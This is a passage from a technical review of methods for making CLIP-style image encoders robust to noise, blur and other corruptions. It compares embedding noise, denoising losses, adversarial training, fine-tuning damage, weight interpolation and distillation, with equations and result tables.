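\text{Cov}(P\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}\left[P\epsilon\epsilon^\top P^\top\right] = P(\sigma^2 I)P^\top = \sigma^2 PP^\top .
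$$

For a patch with two pixel values and the matrix

$$
P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
\sigma^2 PP^\top = \sigma^2\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},
$$

the noise started with equal variance in both directions but now has four times as much in the first as in the second. Noise with equal variance in every direction is called isotropic.

Their method, Aether, avoids this distortion by adding isotropic noise $\eta$ of variance 1 directly to the patch embeddings $Z$:

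$$
\tilde Z = \sqrt{\alpha}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta .
$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, the model keeps 95% of each value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. If the original values have variance 1, the total variance remains $0.9 + 0.1 = 1$. If their variance is only 0.1, the remaining signal has variance 0.09 and the noise has variance 0.1, so the same setting obscures much of the image. The noise level therefore has to suit the encoder's scale.

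Choi and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise in a pilot study. The ratio in the table is the variance in the strongest direction divided by the variance in the weakest. CUB is a set of bird photographs in which a model must tell similar species apart.

| Noise added to | Variance ratio | CUB accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 8.4 | 79.33% | 80.17% |
| Patch embeddings | 1.15 | 80.89% | 82.25% |

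Noise in the patch embeddings gave better results on both datasets, but Choi and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. The gap in their table is smaller for birds (1.56 points) than for ImageNet (2.08), yet they say it is larger for birds because uneven noise mainly harms fine detail. They also argue that the transformer's skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged, let embedding noise reach later layers. But the same connections carry pixel noise forward once it has passed through the first layer.

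A larger problem is that isotropic embedding noise doesn't match the noise in corrupted images. Camera sensor noise enters through the pixels, so it reaches the patch embeddings with the uneven covariance $\sigma^2 PP^\top$. In the small example with $\sigma = 1$, its variances are 4 and 1. Isotropic noise with the same total variance would have 2.5 in each direction, which is too weak in the first and stronger than necessary in the second. Adding noise to the pixels reproduces the uneven pattern exactly. Isotropic noise may still be a good general regulariser (a method that discourages a model from fitting accidents of its training data), but the derivation doesn't favour it as a defence against noisy images. It resembles fog and blur even less, because they change neighbouring pixels together.

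The CLIP experiments are also fine-tuning experiments, not pre-training ones. Choi and colleagues started from released weights, trained the image encoder further on ImageNet, and reached these accuracies:

| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.05% |
| With standard augmentation | 84.10% |
| With standard augmentation and Aether | 84.37% |

The paper's summary table lists the full 1.32-point gain as Aether's, but standard augmentation accounts for 1.05 points and Aether adds the other 0.27. The standard augmentation blends images, pastes parts of one image onto another, applies random edits and skips parts of the network. Its success with CLIP is evidence against the paper's claim that strong pixel changes are largely ineffective for image-text encoders. The claim may still hold for training on captions, since the ImageNet fine-tuning used class labels.

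For SigLIP 2, the gain over the baseline was 0.15 points. In a separate test of image-caption matching after fine-tuning, CLIP improved by 1.3 points when choosing captions and 0.7 when choosing images. The main paper illustrates robustness to very strong noise with attention maps and reconstructed pictures, but it does not report accuracy on any common-corruption benchmark. Aether is a promising idea to test in contrastive pre-training, but there is no direct evidence yet that it helps CLIP with corrupted images.

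### A denoising loss on the image embedding

Xray-Visual uses noise later in the model and adds a separate loss for removing it. The image encoder first produces its embedding $z$ from an ordinary training image. A small network $E$ compresses this embedding to a tenth of its length, the software adds Gaussian noise $\eta$, and another small network $D$ tries to restore the original. With a squared error, the combined loss is

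$$
L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\left\lVert D(E(z) + \eta) - z\right\rVert^2 .
$$

Mishra and colleagues got the best results with $\lambda = 1$. In a 600,000-step run, ImageNet accuracy rose from 79.09% to 79.39%. They describe the resulting model as more robust to input noise, but they support this with the 0.3-point gain on ordinary ImageNet and do not report a test on common corruptions.

The design gives little reason to expect a large benefit under pixel noise. This loss rewards embeddings that a network can reconstruct from a short, noisy code. It never pairs a noisy image with its clean version, so it doesn't directly train the encoder to give them similar embeddings. The loss would also be zero if every image had the same embedding, so the contrastive loss has to keep the embeddings apart. This is a drawback because corruptions already make embeddings too similar.

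The compression step affected clean accuracy. An earlier version of the idea, for models trained on images alone, compressed the features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. Those directions change as the encoder trains. Mishra and colleagues got lower accuracy with that version, so they had a small network learn the compression along with the rest of the model.

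### Training on adversarial images

ΔCLIP, from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, replaces random noise with the most damaging small change that the training program can find. The goal is

$$
\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L(x + \delta,\, y),
$$

where $\theta$ stands for the image encoder's weights, $y$ for the captions, and $\delta$ for a change of at most $\varepsilon$ to any pixel value. For each batch, the program works out which direction of change in each pixel would raise the contrastive loss, moves the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats this two to four times. It then updates the encoder so that the altered images match their original captions. The text encoder, already trained on clean data, stays fixed.

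Each pixel could change by at most 4/255 of its range for most of the training and 8/255 in the last stage. Changes this small are unlikely to make a caption false. The main disadvantage is the extra computation, because each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the model. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. Their ViT-H/14 model took about a week to train on a large cluster of Google TPUs.

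ΔCLIP scored 74.8% on clean ImageNet images and 60.0% on attacked ones, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for 336-pixel images scored 76.6% and 0%. The two models differ in size, data and captions, so the small gap on clean images is not a controlled estimate of how much the defence lowers accuracy. ΔCLIP also scored much lower on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A (46.1% against 77.5%), though OpenAI's data seems to suit that test particularly well. The paper reports results on clean images, natural changes and attacks, but not on common corruptions, and Wang and colleagues state that they studied only adversarial robustness.

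A simple calculation shows why some of the protection might carry over to random noise. Suppose a model's score depends on $n$ pixel values and changes at the same rate $a$ for each. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ mostly cancels out, so it typically moves the score by $a\sigma\sqrt n$. An attack moves every pixel in the harmful direction and shifts the score by $a\varepsilon n$. The ratio is

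$$
\frac{a\varepsilon n}{a\sigma\sqrt n} = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt n}{\sigma}.
$$

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$ and strong noise of $\sigma = 0.2$, the ratio is about 30. The attack does far more damage than the noise, even though it changes each pixel by less than a tenth of the noise's typical change.

This assumes that the score changes at a constant rate, which is unrealistic for a deep network facing strong noise. It also doesn't cover fog or contrast changes, which shift large areas of the picture by much more than 4/255. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which adversarial training made image models rely on broad patterns and weakened them against corruptions that alter those patterns. Adversarial pre-training therefore takes a lot of compute and may not help someone whose problem is bad weather, and ΔCLIP's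 scores on attacked images can't replace an ImageNet-C test.

### Controlled tests without captions

The best controlled experiment on corrupted pre-training images uses DINOv2, which learns by matching the features of different crops from the same image. Zhang and colleagues trained two small vision transformers for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on 50,000 ImageNet photographs in 100 classes. One was trained on ordinary images and the other on images with Gaussian noise in a randomly placed square. They then trained a linear probe on each frozen encoder and tested it on the 15 standard corruptions and the four development ones.

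The table averages their results within groups of corruptions, which they sorted by the scale of the patterns affected.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise patches | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.5% | 74.1% | +0.6 |
| Four kinds of noise | 22.9% | 47.4% | +24.5 |
| Brightness, contrast, fog, frost | 46.4% | 48.6% | +2.2 |
| Five kinds of blur, and snow | 35.0% | 34.5% | −0.5 |
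| Elastic distortion, JPEG, pixelation, saturation, spatter | 51.9% | 52.5% | +0.6 |
| All 19 corruptions | 39.3% | 44.9% | +5.6 |

Adding noise during pre-training doubled accuracy on noisy images and raised accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points. But the four kinds of noise accounted for 92% of the total gain across the 19 corruptions. Accuracy on the other 15 rose by an average of only 0.6 points, and accuracy under Gaussian blur fell by 1.8 points. Mintun and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added noise patches while training on labelled images.

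The small differences may be due to chance. With 5,000 test photographs, the margin of error for a single accuracy near 50% is about 1.4 points, and no variation across repeated runs was reported. The linear probes were also reportedly trained on clean validation images, the same photographs that appear corrupted in the test. If so, the absolute scores are too high, although both models had the same advantage. Neither issue could plausibly explain a 24-point gain on noise.

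The full FastDINOv2 recipe trains the model on 112-pixel-wide images, which lack fine detail, for the first 75% of training, then on 224-pixel images with noise patches. On the 100-class test, this raised average corrupted accuracy from 46.8% to 52.9%, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same (78.4% against 78.6%). Nine of the 15 corruptions other than noise improved by more than half a point, including contrast by 4.6 points and frost by 3.7, so the early low-resolution stage may help with a wider range of corruptions.

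The advantage disappeared in a larger test. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a ViT-B/16, the FastDINOv2 model had an ImageNet-C error of 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2%. The recipe did cut training time from 16.6 days to 10.3, so it matched the baseline's robustness with less computation. Because this run changed both the resolution schedule and the noise, it can't show whether noise patches alone would still have helped at that scale. It does show that a six-point gain on a small dataset may not carry over to a large one.

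*FastDINOv2* puts the noise at the end of training, but noise can also alternate with clean data. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, tested this with image classifiers trained on labelled data. Their schedule repeats a cycle of $P$ clean epochs followed by $L$ noisy ones. The clean epochs are meant to keep the model from forgetting fine detail, while the noisy epochs discourage it from relying too closely on exact pixel values.

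They explain the effect with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near the clean image. For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average loss is approximately

$$
\mathbb{E}[L(x + \delta)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{Tr}(H),
$$

where $\text{Tr}(H)$ adds up how sharply the loss curves as each pixel changes. The first-order effect vanishes because positive and negative noise cancel. As a one-pixel example, let the loss be $ax^2$, so that $H = 2a$. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ adds 0.1 to the average loss when $a = 10$ and only 0.01 when $a = 1$. Training on noise thus favours a model whose loss changes gently around each image.

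Impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with black or white, also adds a first-order term because a dark pixel can only become brighter and a bright one only darker. Wiemann and colleagues found that convolutional networks benefited more from impulse noise and transformers more from Gaussian noise. The theory is only a rough guide at the strengths they used, because its approximation is reliable only for small changes. Up to 65% of the pixels could be replaced, each with pure black or white.

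Noisy images can also produce weight updates that are much larger or smaller than usual. To prevent this, the method rescales each noisy update to 0.4 times the typical size of an update in the last clean epoch. This rescaling adds almost no computation because it needs no extra passes through the model.

Wiemann and colleagues report higher accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, including CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. But they trained only the CIFAR-100 network from scratch. The ImageNet experiments fine-tuned other researchers' pre-trained models, so they do not test the schedule in large-scale pre-training. The benchmarks also include Gaussian and impulse noise, the two kinds used in training, so results on blur, weather and digital corruptions are a better test of whether the benefit generalizes.

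A CLIP version would have to alternate blocks of batches instead of whole epochs, because large image-text runs may pass through their data only a few times. Making every image in a batch noisy would also remove the comparisons between clean and noisy images that keep their similarity scores on the same scale.

### The missing experiment

None of these image-text studies pre-trains the same CLIP-style model with and without added corruptions and compares the two on ImageNet-C. The comparison would be feasible at a small scale. In Vasu and colleagues' ablation setup, a ViT-B/16 trains on 12.8 million pairs for 30,000 steps, which at their reported speed takes about 25 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Training four versions with three random seeds each would take about two weeks on one such machine, if corrupting the images doesn't slow down training.

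| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Control | Random cropping only |
| Pixel corruption | Half of the images in each batch also receive noise or blur of random strength |
| Patch-embedding noise | The model adds isotropic noise after the first layer |
| Matched copies | Captions go with clean images, and corrupted copies of some images must match the clean embeddings |

All four versions should use the same images, captions, batch size and number of steps. The noise level in the third version needs tuning on separate corruptions, so that a poor setting does not decide the result. The version with matched copies takes slightly more compute, so the control should also get a second, longer run that uses the same total compute.

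The main result would be zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-C, with noise and blur reported separately from weather and digital corruptions. ImageNet-C̄ or LAION-C could test whether any gain extends to distortions unlike those used in training. A small set of pictures with competing captions, such as "a red car" and "a blue car" or "a clear day" and "a foggy day", would show whether the model had become robust by ignoring details that captions describe.

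One more comparison would show whether the corruptions need to be added during pre-training. The researchers could briefly fine-tune the finished control model on the same corrupted image-caption pairs. If it matched the model that had seen corruptions from the start, there would be little reason to repeat a compute-intensive pre-training run. Otherwise, the next step would be to repeat the best version and its control on a billion pairs, since the small control model would probably reach only about 45% on clean ImageNet and the FastDINOv2 gain disappeared with a much smaller increase in scale.

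## Fine-tuning or distilling a finished model

Starting from a released model avoids pre-training, but fine-tuning changes weights that already work. A museum might fine-tune CLIP to sort its catalogue and make the model less robust without noticing. A camera manufacturer might fine-tune CLIP on blurred or noisy images to make it more robust, but this can also damage the model's existing robustness.

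### How fine-tuning for a task can reduce robustness

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, measured this damage with a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark). It combines eight altered versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, drawings, sketches and newly collected photographs. The tester fine-tunes a model on one set and tests it on the other seven. If $A_0^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on set $j$ before fine-tuning and $A_i^{(j)}$ the accuracy after fine-tuning on set $i$, the robustness improvement is

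$$
\text{RI}_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \ne i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_0^{(j)}\right).
$$

A negative score means the model became less accurate on the other sets. The mean robustness improvement (mRI) is the average score over all eight choices of fine-tuning set.

The main experiment used CLIP models whose ViT-B/16 encoders other researchers had already fine-tuned on ImageNet's large training set, not zero-shot models. After this fine-tuning, OpenAI's model had higher clean accuracy (85.3%, up from 64.4%) and higher average ImageNet-C accuracy (62.6%, up from 38.2%). Fine-tuning for a task therefore doesn't always harm robustness. In this experiment, robustness fell in the next round of fine-tuning, which used much smaller datasets.

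Ordinary fine-tuning (updating all the weights) on ImageNet-V2 lowered the ImageNet-C accuracy of the model pre-trained on LAION-2B from 63.0% to 24.5%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, which has only 7,500 photographs, lowered it to 8.5%. The OpenAI model's accuracy fell similarly, from 62.6% to 25.7% with ImageNet-V2 and to 8.9% with ImageNet-A.

Some other methods, including linear probes, preserved much more. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) updates all the weights but penalises changes to those that mattered most for the earlier task. The table gives results for the LAION-2B model.

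| Method | Fit to ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C afterwards | Fit to ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 75.6% | 63.0% | 41.5% | 63.0% |
| All weights | 100% | 24.5% | 100% | 8.5% |
| EWC | 83.8% | 51.4% | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| LoRA | 78.1% | 62.0% | 58.6% | 62.2% |
| Linear probe | 82.8% | 62.3% | 77.2% | 62.7% |

The "fit" columns give accuracy on the images used for fine-tuning, so they don't measure how well the model would classify new photographs. The linear probe is still the best compromise here, because it fitted both datasets better than LoRA and lost less than one point on corrupted images.

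LoRA's good result depends on the starting model. Its mRI was −3.6 points with OpenAI's ImageNet-tuned encoder but −49.2 with the zero-shot version of the same encoder, worse than updating all the weights (−31.2). Training only a few parameters can still change the model's behavior a lot.

### The optimiser explains much of the collapse

The full fine-tuning figures come from a setting that is unusually damaging for CLIP. Hwang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001, which is common for ImageNet classifiers. When they switched to the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model's mRI improved from −38.1 to −4.8, and the model still fitted 99.7% of the training images. For the zero-shot LAION-2B model, the loss shrank from 37.4 points to 2.6.

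One likely reason is that AdamW limits how far each weight can move. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so the weight typically moves by about the learning rate at each step. ImageNet-A gives 118 batches of 64 images, or 1,180 steps over ten epochs. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight can move by only about 0.012 in total. SGD has no such limit, because larger gradients produce larger steps. The limit helps only if the learning rate is low enough. At a learning rate of 0.001, AdamW did even worse than SGD, with an mRI of −56.1.

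Hwang and colleagues emphasise a different cause, the size of the pre-training dataset. When zero-shot ViT-B/32 models were fine-tuned with SGD, the loss was 7.3 points after pre-training on LAION-100M, 23.8 after LAION-400M and 33.0 after LAION-2B. With AdamW, the CLIP models pre-trained on LAION-2B and OpenAI's data also lost the most among the ImageNet-tuned models, but the differences were only a few points. Someone who has already chosen CLIP would therefore do better to use a low AdamW learning rate than to look for a model trained on less data.

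When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the zero-shot LAION-2B model on subsets of ImageNet's training photographs, smaller subsets hurt performance more on both clean and altered test sets.

After SGD fine-tuning on the clean ImageNet validation set, the LAION-2B model labelled 99.9% of those photographs correctly. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 63.0% to 41.8%, even though ImageNet-C contains corrupted copies of the same photographs. In the same test, a supervised model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k improved from 66.5% to 69.7%.

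### Weight interpolation

Weight interpolation tries to undo some of the damage after training. If $\theta_0$ contains the original weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the mixed model has weights

$$
\theta = (1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1 .
$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one, and $\alpha = 0.5$ averages their weights. The result is one network the same size as the original, so it runs just as fast. The best-known version for CLIP is WiSE-FT.

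A simple model shows why averaging might work. Suppose the original weights minimise the loss on old data, the fine-tuned weights minimise the loss on new data, and both losses are quadratic along the line between the two sets of weights. The loss above the minimum is then proportional to $\alpha^2$ on old data and to $(1-\alpha)^2$ on new data.

| $\alpha$ | Share of the new-task gain obtained | Share of the old-task harm suffered |
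|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The first small step from the original model's weights towards the fine-tuned model's weights barely increases the old loss, because that loss is flat near its minimum. This calculation fails if the path between the two models crosses a region where both the old and new losses are high.

For a vision transformer trained only on labelled ImageNet photographs, averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning gave higher accuracy on ImageNet-C than using either set alone. The original model scored 54.6%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-A reduced accuracy to 51.3%, while the averaged weights reached 57.0%. With fine-tuning on ImageNet-R, the figures were 53.9% and 58.7%.

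CLIP did not benefit in the same way. The table shows the mRI of the two ImageNet-tuned CLIP models. The mRI covers natural photographs and drawings as well as ImageNet-C.

| Pre-training data | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −38.0 | −18.1 | −1.6 |
| LAION-2B | −38.1 | −21.6 | −2.4 |

Averaging halved the loss at best. Mixing in the fine-tuned weights at only 10% almost removed it, but the original model, which needs no fine-tuning, scores zero by definition. Hwang and colleagues also chose this ratio by its test score, so the results in the last column are optimistic.

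The ImageNet-A experiment suggests that the interpolation path was not a simple parabola. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the LAION-2B model's accuracy on its own fine-tuning images rose only from 41.5% to 46.5%, while its accuracy on the other sets fell by an average of 39.1 points. SGD had probably moved the weights too far for averaging to work. Interpolation could work better after gentle AdamW fine-tuning, and testing several values of $\alpha$ requires no further training.

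Another option is to change less of the network. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a single layer of a ViT-L/14 CLIP model on tasks such as reading digits, then interpolated its weights. They report that this reduced robustness less than fine-tuning and interpolating the whole model. They illustrate the result on ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and sculptures, so it doesn't show whether the advantage holds under noise or blur. In their ImageNet-C test, edits to an older convolutional classifier generally lowered its accuracy on corrupted images.

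### Fine-tuning on corrupted images with labels

The most direct way to fine-tune for robustness is to corrupt labelled photographs and train the model to give the original labels. ImageNet-RIB includes an extreme version, in which the model trains on ImageNet-C. For the LAION-2B model, SGD fine-tuning of all the weights raised accuracy on those images to 100% but lowered average accuracy on the seven other sets by 12.9 points. The drop was 1.7 points with EWC and 2.0 with a linear probe.

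The 12.9-point figure probably understates the damage on new photographs. Two of the seven other sets are cartoon and drawing versions of the ImageNet validation photographs, and the model had just trained on corrupted copies of those same photographs. Its accuracy on the drawings rose from 58.4% to 85.1%, so large losses on other sets must have offset that gain.

RobustMedCLIP takes a CLIP-style model trained on medical data and adapts its image encoder with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, using a few labelled examples from each type of scan. This suits hospitals, which often have few labelled images. The ImageNet-RIB results are a reason to also test such a model on scan types outside the tuning set, because tuning might help it cope with noisy X-rays but make it worse on microscope slides.

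Counterfactual augmentation generates versions of the training images in which some detail, such as the background, has changed but the label is still correct. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy from 72.76% to 76.72% on noisy images and from 89.50% to 92.74% on clean ones.

Most of this gain also appears on clean images. Accuracy rose by 3.96 points on noisy images and 3.24 on clean ones, so the gap between them narrowed by only 0.72 points, from 16.74 to 16.02. The method also removed a larger share of the errors on clean images (31%, from 10.50% to 7.26% of images) than on noisy ones (15%). It may still be worth using because it improves accuracy on both kinds of image, but its noise score is weak evidence that changing backgrounds teaches a model to handle noise.

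### Matching corrupted images to clean embeddings

Distillation can work without labels. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original image encoder, $f_0$, and receives the clean image $x$. The student $f$ starts with the same weights and receives the corrupted image $T(x)$. Training adjusts the student so that its embedding of the corrupted image matches the teacher's embedding of the clean one.

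The simplest loss is the squared distance between the two embeddings. Because both have length 1,

$$
\lVert f(T(x)) - f_0(x)\rVert^2
= \lVert f(T(x))\rVert^2 + \lVert f_0(x)\rVert^2 - 2f(T(x))\cdot f_0(x)
= 2 - 2f(T(x))\cdot f_0(x).
$$

Minimising the distance is therefore the same as maximising cosine similarity. This loss resembles the matched-copies loss proposed earlier for pre-training, but here the target comes from a frozen model.

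The text encoder can stay as it is because the student aims for embeddings that already work with it. How close must the student get? Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between the student's and the teacher's embeddings. For two class texts $t_a$ and $t_b$, the correct text's lead can change by at most

$$
\left|\left(f(T(x)) - f_0(x)\right)\cdot(t_a - t_b)\right| \le \varepsilon\,\lVert t_a - t_b\rVert .
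$$

In the earlier diagram example, the correct text led by 0.055. If the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 1.6} = 0.632$. The label is certain to stay the same if $\varepsilon$ is below $0.055/0.632 = 0.087$, which requires a cosine similarity above 0.996 between student and teacher. Most embedding errors do not point in the worst possible direction, so a lower similarity is usually enough. Still, an average similarity of 0.95 is not enough by itself to establish that zero-shot labels will stay the same.

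Ravula, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations*, added a term that pushes the student away from other images. If $K_{ij} = f(T(x_i)) \cdot f_0(x_j)$ is the similarity between corrupted image $i$ and clean image $j$, their loss for a batch of $N$ images is

$$
L_{\text{distil}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{K_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{K_{ij}/\tau}}
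= -\frac{1}{\tau N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_{ii} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{K_{ij}/\tau}.
$$

The term with $K_{ii}$ pulls each corrupted image towards its own clean version. The last term grows when a corrupted image resembles other clean images, so it opposes the crowding of embeddings that corruption causes. The most similar images receive the strongest push. At a temperature of 0.01, an image whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight.

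In their test with 90% to 99% of pixels missing, squared distance alone performed worst of the losses they compared. But the extra term can't restore information that the corruption has destroyed. If blur makes a husky and a wolf look identical, the student must give both pictures the same embedding, even if the teacher's embeddings are very different. The student can recover the clean embeddings exactly only if any two images that look the same after corruption also had the same clean embedding.

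### The 2021 CLIP experiments and a 2026 successor

Ravula and colleagues used a ResNet-101 CLIP encoder as the teacher and as the starting point for each student. They trained a separate student for each kind and strength of corruption on ImageNet-100, then froze it and trained a linear probe on its embeddings. For their baseline, they took a ResNet-101 classifier pre-trained on all of ImageNet and fine-tuned all its weights on the corrupted images and their labels.

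Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, revisited the idea with a ViT-B/16 trained by DINO, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2. Their student matches the teacher in three places. The global loss compares the vectors that summarise the whole image, the patch loss compares the vectors for each patch, and the attention loss compares how strongly the summary vector draws on each patch. The total is

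$$
L = \lVert h_S - h_T\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\lVert h_S^p - h_T^p\rVert^2 + 50\,L_{\text{attention}},
$$

where $h_T$ and $h_S$ are the teacher's and student's summary vectors, $h_T^p$ and $h_S^p$ are their vectors for patch $p$, and $P$ is the number of patches. The factor of 50 compensates for the small size of the attention loss. After 25 epochs of distillation without labels, they fine-tuned the student on labelled corrupted images.

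The table compares both methods with their own baselines on ImageNet-100. Each model was tested on the corruption it was trained on, at the same strength.

| Corruption | 2021 baseline | 2021 distilled CLIP | 2026 baseline | 2026 distilled DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 75.8% | 81.3% | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 71.4% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Moderate blur | 76.4% | 83.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
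| Strong blur | 68.9% | 77.8% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| 75% of pixels missing | 75.7% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 85.4% |
| 90% of pixels missing | 74.1% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 81.9% |

The average gain was 7.2 points in 2021 and 2.5 in 2026. The 2026 figure is probably the better estimate of what distillation adds, because that year's baseline started from the same DINO weights as the student. The 2021 baseline lacked CLIP's much larger pre-training set, which explains some of its disadvantage. The two baselines also differ in architecture, so the comparison is rough. Even the 2026 gain may come partly from extra training, since the student saw the images during distillation and again during labelled fine-tuning.

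The advantage was often larger on other datasets. Under strong noise, the 2026 student scored 92.1% on STL-10, a small set of everyday photographs, and the baseline scored 80.0%. On tissue images from CAMELYON17, the student scored 65.2% and the baseline 55.9%. The 2021 results were less consistent. The distilled CLIP model scored 9.2 points higher than its baseline on 100 other ImageNet classes under noise, but 3.8 points lower on chest X-rays.

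Distillation also reduces the need for labels. The 2021 CLIP student, using only 10% of the labels for its linear probe, scored 73.1% under the strongest noise, higher than the baseline that used all the labels. Under mild noise it scored slightly lower than the baseline, at 81.0% against 82.2%. Distillation therefore helps a user with thousands of unlabelled photographs and a few hundred labelled ones more than a user with labels for everything.

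Alexis and colleagues found that matching only the summary vector gave most of the benefit. It scored 84.05% under strong noise, compared with 84.64% for the full method, and 83.56% under strong blur, compared with 83.94%. Someone adapting CLIP could reasonably start by matching only the final image embedding, since zero-shot classification uses no other image features.

They also suggest that DINO's features are better targets than CLIP's. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the CLIP method used a ResNet and theirs used a vision transformer. When they reran the CLIP method with labelled fine-tuning, it still scored higher than theirs with 90% of the pixels missing (83.9% against 81.9%). A fair test would distil a CLIP transformer and a DINO transformer of the same size with the same loss.

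All these accuracies come from classifiers trained on labels, so they don't measure how well a distilled CLIP encoder works with its original text embeddings. Fine-tuning on labels could also make the student's outputs differ more from the teacher's again. Users who want to keep zero-shot classification should stop after distillation and test the student with class descriptions.

### Low-resolution images

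*LR0.FM*, a benchmark of zero-shot classification on low-resolution images, also proposes a remedy. To preserve the original model, it freezes the pre-trained transformer and adds a small number of trainable vectors, called tokens, to its layers. Training brings the modified model's features for a low-resolution copy of an image closer to the original model's features for the sharp version. An image generator produces the training images, so the method needs no labelled photographs from the target task.

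Because the weights are frozen, removing the tokens restores the original model. Clean accuracy can still drop while the tokens are in place, because they alter the features of every image. Including sharp images in the student's training would help keep the tokens from changing those images' features.

Low resolution also suits distillation because shrinking a sharp photograph produces an accurate low-resolution copy, whereas artificial fog or night-time noise may look quite different from the real thing. Distillation cannot recover detail that has disappeared, such as the lettering on a distant sign.

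### One specialist per corruption or one general student

Both distillation experiments trained models specialized for particular corruptions. Ravula and colleagues acknowledge that using their method requires knowing the type of corruption in advance, and Alexis and colleagues list the need for a separate encoder for each corruption as a limitation. Knowing the exact strength of the corruption is less important. A CLIP student trained on noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.3 was still more accurate than its baseline at 0.35 to 0.5, although both became less accurate.

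Specialists make sense for a fixed camera with a known fault. In other settings, the system must first decide which encoder to use, and each mistake sends an image to the wrong specialist. Let $a_s$ be a specialist's accuracy on its own corruption, $a_w$ its accuracy on the wrong one, and $a_g$ the accuracy of a general student. If the system picks the right specialist with probability $q$, specialists win when

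$$
q\,a_s + (1-q)\,a_w > a_g, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{a_g - a_w}{a_s - a_w}.
$$

With invented accuracies of 84%, 60% and 80%, the system must choose the right specialist more than 83% of the time. CLIP's zero-shot recognition of corruptions would be far too unreliable, since it was only 23.5% accurate in tests by Adachi and colleagues. A small classifier trained to recognise corruptions would be more likely to succeed. Real photographs can also be dark, noisy and blurred at once, in which case no single specialist is the right one.

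A general student trains on a mixture of $C$ corruptions. If corruption $T_c$ has probability $\pi_c$ in the mixture, its loss is

$$
L_{\text{general}} = \sum_{c=0}^{C}\pi_c\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert f(T_c(x)) - f_0(x)\rVert^2\right],
$$

where $T_0$ leaves the image unchanged. The clean images matter because they penalise the student for drifting away from the original model when nothing is wrong. Specialists usually lack this protection, since they may never see a clean picture.

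A general student has to handle every corruption, so it may do worse on each than the matching specialist. A direct comparison would train both kinds of student from the same CLIP transformer on the same photographs, give each model the same total number of training steps, and include images with two corruptions at once. Without that result, a general student is the safer default for a camera that faces changing conditions, because it doesn't require identifying which corruption is present.

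### The same loss against attacks and inside language models

FARE, a method for making CLIP robust to adversarial attacks, combines this loss with the same kind of adversarial search as ΔCLIP:

$$
\min_{f}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\lVert f(x_i + \delta) - f_0(x_i)\rVert^2 .
$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits each pixel's change, and the search looks for a change $\delta$ that moves the student's embedding far from the original, rather than one that raises the contrastive loss. FARE needs no labels or captions and leaves the text encoder unchanged. It can also replace the image encoder in a multimodal language model (one that accepts image features as input) without retraining the language model.

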